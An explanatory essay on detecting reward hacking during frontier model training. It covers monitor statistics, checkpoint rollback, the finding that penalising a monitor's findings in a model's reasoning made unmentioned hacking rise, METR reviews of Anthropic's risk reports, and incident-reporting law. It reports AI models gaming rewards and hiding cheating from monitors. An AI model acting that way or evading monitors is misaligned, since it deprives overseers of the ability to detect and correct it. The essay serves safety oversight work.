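Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of a million episodes, and the screen has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. It flags 95 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 ordinary episodes, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The table adds a reviewing model that keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones.

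| Stage | Real cases left | Ordinary episodes left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the screen | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After review by a model | 86 | 200 | 30% |

People now have 286 transcripts to read instead of 10,000, few enough for a small team to finish in a week. The figures depend on the screen and the reviewing model making unrelated mistakes. If the same persuasive reasoning misleads both, the review removes many more of the real cases.

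Seven in ten of the transcripts that reach people are still false alarms, and reviewers who expect this may start dismissing flags too readily, as some of Anthropic's did. A team can measure the problem by planting known cases in the queue. If the process catches all 59 planted cases, the team can be 95% confident that its recall for cases like those is at least 95%. The most important limit is that planted cases resemble what their writers imagined, so the result may not hold for other kinds.

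Trainers can also look for a change in the number of flags before anyone sorts them. If the behaviour becomes five times as common, at 0.05%, the screen flags about 10,470 episodes per million instead of 10,094. Chance typically moves the total by about 100, so a rise of nearly 400 would stand out. A batch of new tasks that trigger the screen could cause the same rise, so trainers should compare counts within each environment. The count is similar to the behaviour statistics logged in games, and trainers could run a change detector on it.

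### What late notice costs

The best response to a dangerous action is to stop it. In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier it had built for its security tests, which blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But blocking an action doesn't remove a bad habit the model has already learned in training. For that, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the habit formed and fix the environment that caused it.

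The cost depends on how long the habit went unnoticed and how far apart the checkpoints are. If somebody notices a shift a time d after it began, and the program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals of length c, the developer loses on average

d + c/2

of training, and at most d + c. With a delay of 12 hours and hourly checkpoints, the average loss is 12.5 hours. With weekly checkpoints it is four days, and it can reach seven and a half. Anthropic's February rollback cost three days.

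Frontier checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so a developer may want to delete old ones. But if a habit began before the oldest remaining checkpoint, the developer can no longer return to a model without it. One compromise is to keep checkpoints that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days old. A developer who notices a habit five days after it began can then return to the eight-day-old checkpoint. If the developer notices a habit 1 to 32 days after it began, going back discards less than about twice that many days of training.

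Someone also has to find a checkpoint without the habit. If the habit persists once it appears, a binary search will find where it began among 64 checkpoints in six tests. But if the behaviour occurs in only 0.01% of episodes, each test needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer who runs fewer episodes may restore a checkpoint in which the model has already begun to learn the habit.

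### Why developers shouldn't train against the monitor

An easier response would be to subtract reward whenever the monitor finds evidence of cheating. Google did something similar by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

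*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

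Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126. The hacks that the model didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46, and those it did mention would fall from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would show a fall of more than half while hacking grew by a quarter, and the developer would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect may differ in size in a large one. Google analysed it afterwards, and the comparison between the two runs mattered more than any alarm. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

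Developers can still act on a monitor's findings by repairing environments or restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic also modified the classifier it added to its riskier training environments, to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. None of these options completely removes the pressure toward bad behavior that the monitor misses. If a developer keeps rolling back until the monitor flags nothing, the final model may still behave badly in ways the monitor can't detect. But rolling back only selects among a few versions of the model, whereas a penalty in the reward influences every update.

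### Whether the methods would detect a higher risk

A quiet monitor is good evidence of safety only if it would have raised an alarm in a dangerous run. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its tests give a reassuring result for 95% of safe models. If the tests also give a reassuring result for 80% of dangerous models, that result should lower the developer's estimate of danger only from 10% to 8.6%. If they do so for just 10% of dangerous models, the estimate should fall to 1.2%.

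METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to training intended to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

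The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, which makes the criticism it let through more credible. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

Other AI companies share this difficulty with Anthropic. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on various tests of good behaviour, but Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing safety claims has got ahead of the science needed to check them.

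### Whether to expect abrupt shifts

The best argument for expecting game-like shifts in frontier runs is that training reinforces whatever earns reward. Once a model has stumbled on a trick, each success makes the next more likely. In a simple model of this process, the frequency p of the trick changes at the rate

dp/dt = a p (1 − p),

where a is larger the more the trick pays. Growth is slow while the trick is rare, fast when it is moderately common, and slow again once it has almost taken over. The trick needs a time of 4.4/a to go from 10% of episodes to 90%, but 7.0/a to go from 0.01% to 10%. If the conspicuous part of the change takes a day, the trick has already spent about 38 hours above 0.01%. A monitor that can measure rare behaviour could use that time to give a warning.

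In Beigi and colleagues' experiments with planted loopholes, hacking became common within a few dozen training steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Unlike a self-play agent, a frontier model has no opponent whose new strategy forces it to adapt, and a trick that works in one environment may fail in the next. Even if the model adopts a trick abruptly in each environment, its average performance across them may rise gradually. A new release can look like a sudden jump to a customer even when the developer has watched the model improve steadily for months.

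Some worrying habits don't become more common during training. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its incidents, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but their frequency didn't increase as training went on, so an alarm for sudden changes would not have detected the habit. Tracking how often it occurred might have drawn attention to it, but only if someone had decided that its usual level was too high.

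It may be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, even one fixed in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that models from 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. But METR, which had access to extensive unpublished data, thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

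Games are a good guide to how a trick that earns more reward takes over one environment, but a poor guide to behaviour that stays rare or appears only in unusual circumstances. A developer has reason to watch for both, and the second kind takes more reading of transcripts because it won't show up as a jump in a training curve. The published evidence is mostly average rates for whole runs, and it is too thin to show which kind is more common in frontier training.

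### What developers must report

Current American state laws require developers to report some incidents, but few of the strategy shifts described so far would qualify. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Release isn't a condition, so a model still in reinforcement learning can count. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

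- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the last can apply when nobody has been hurt, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A model that wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer would almost certainly fall outside the definition. One that learned to hide its cheating from a training monitor might fall within it, but only if the developer concluded that the deception made a catastrophe more likely.

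A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents, though the law doesn't require a particular kind of monitoring. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers above the same revenue threshold 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

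California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, not from when it happens. If the incident that Anthropic overlooked from January to August had met the legal definition, those seven months would not have counted towards the deadline.
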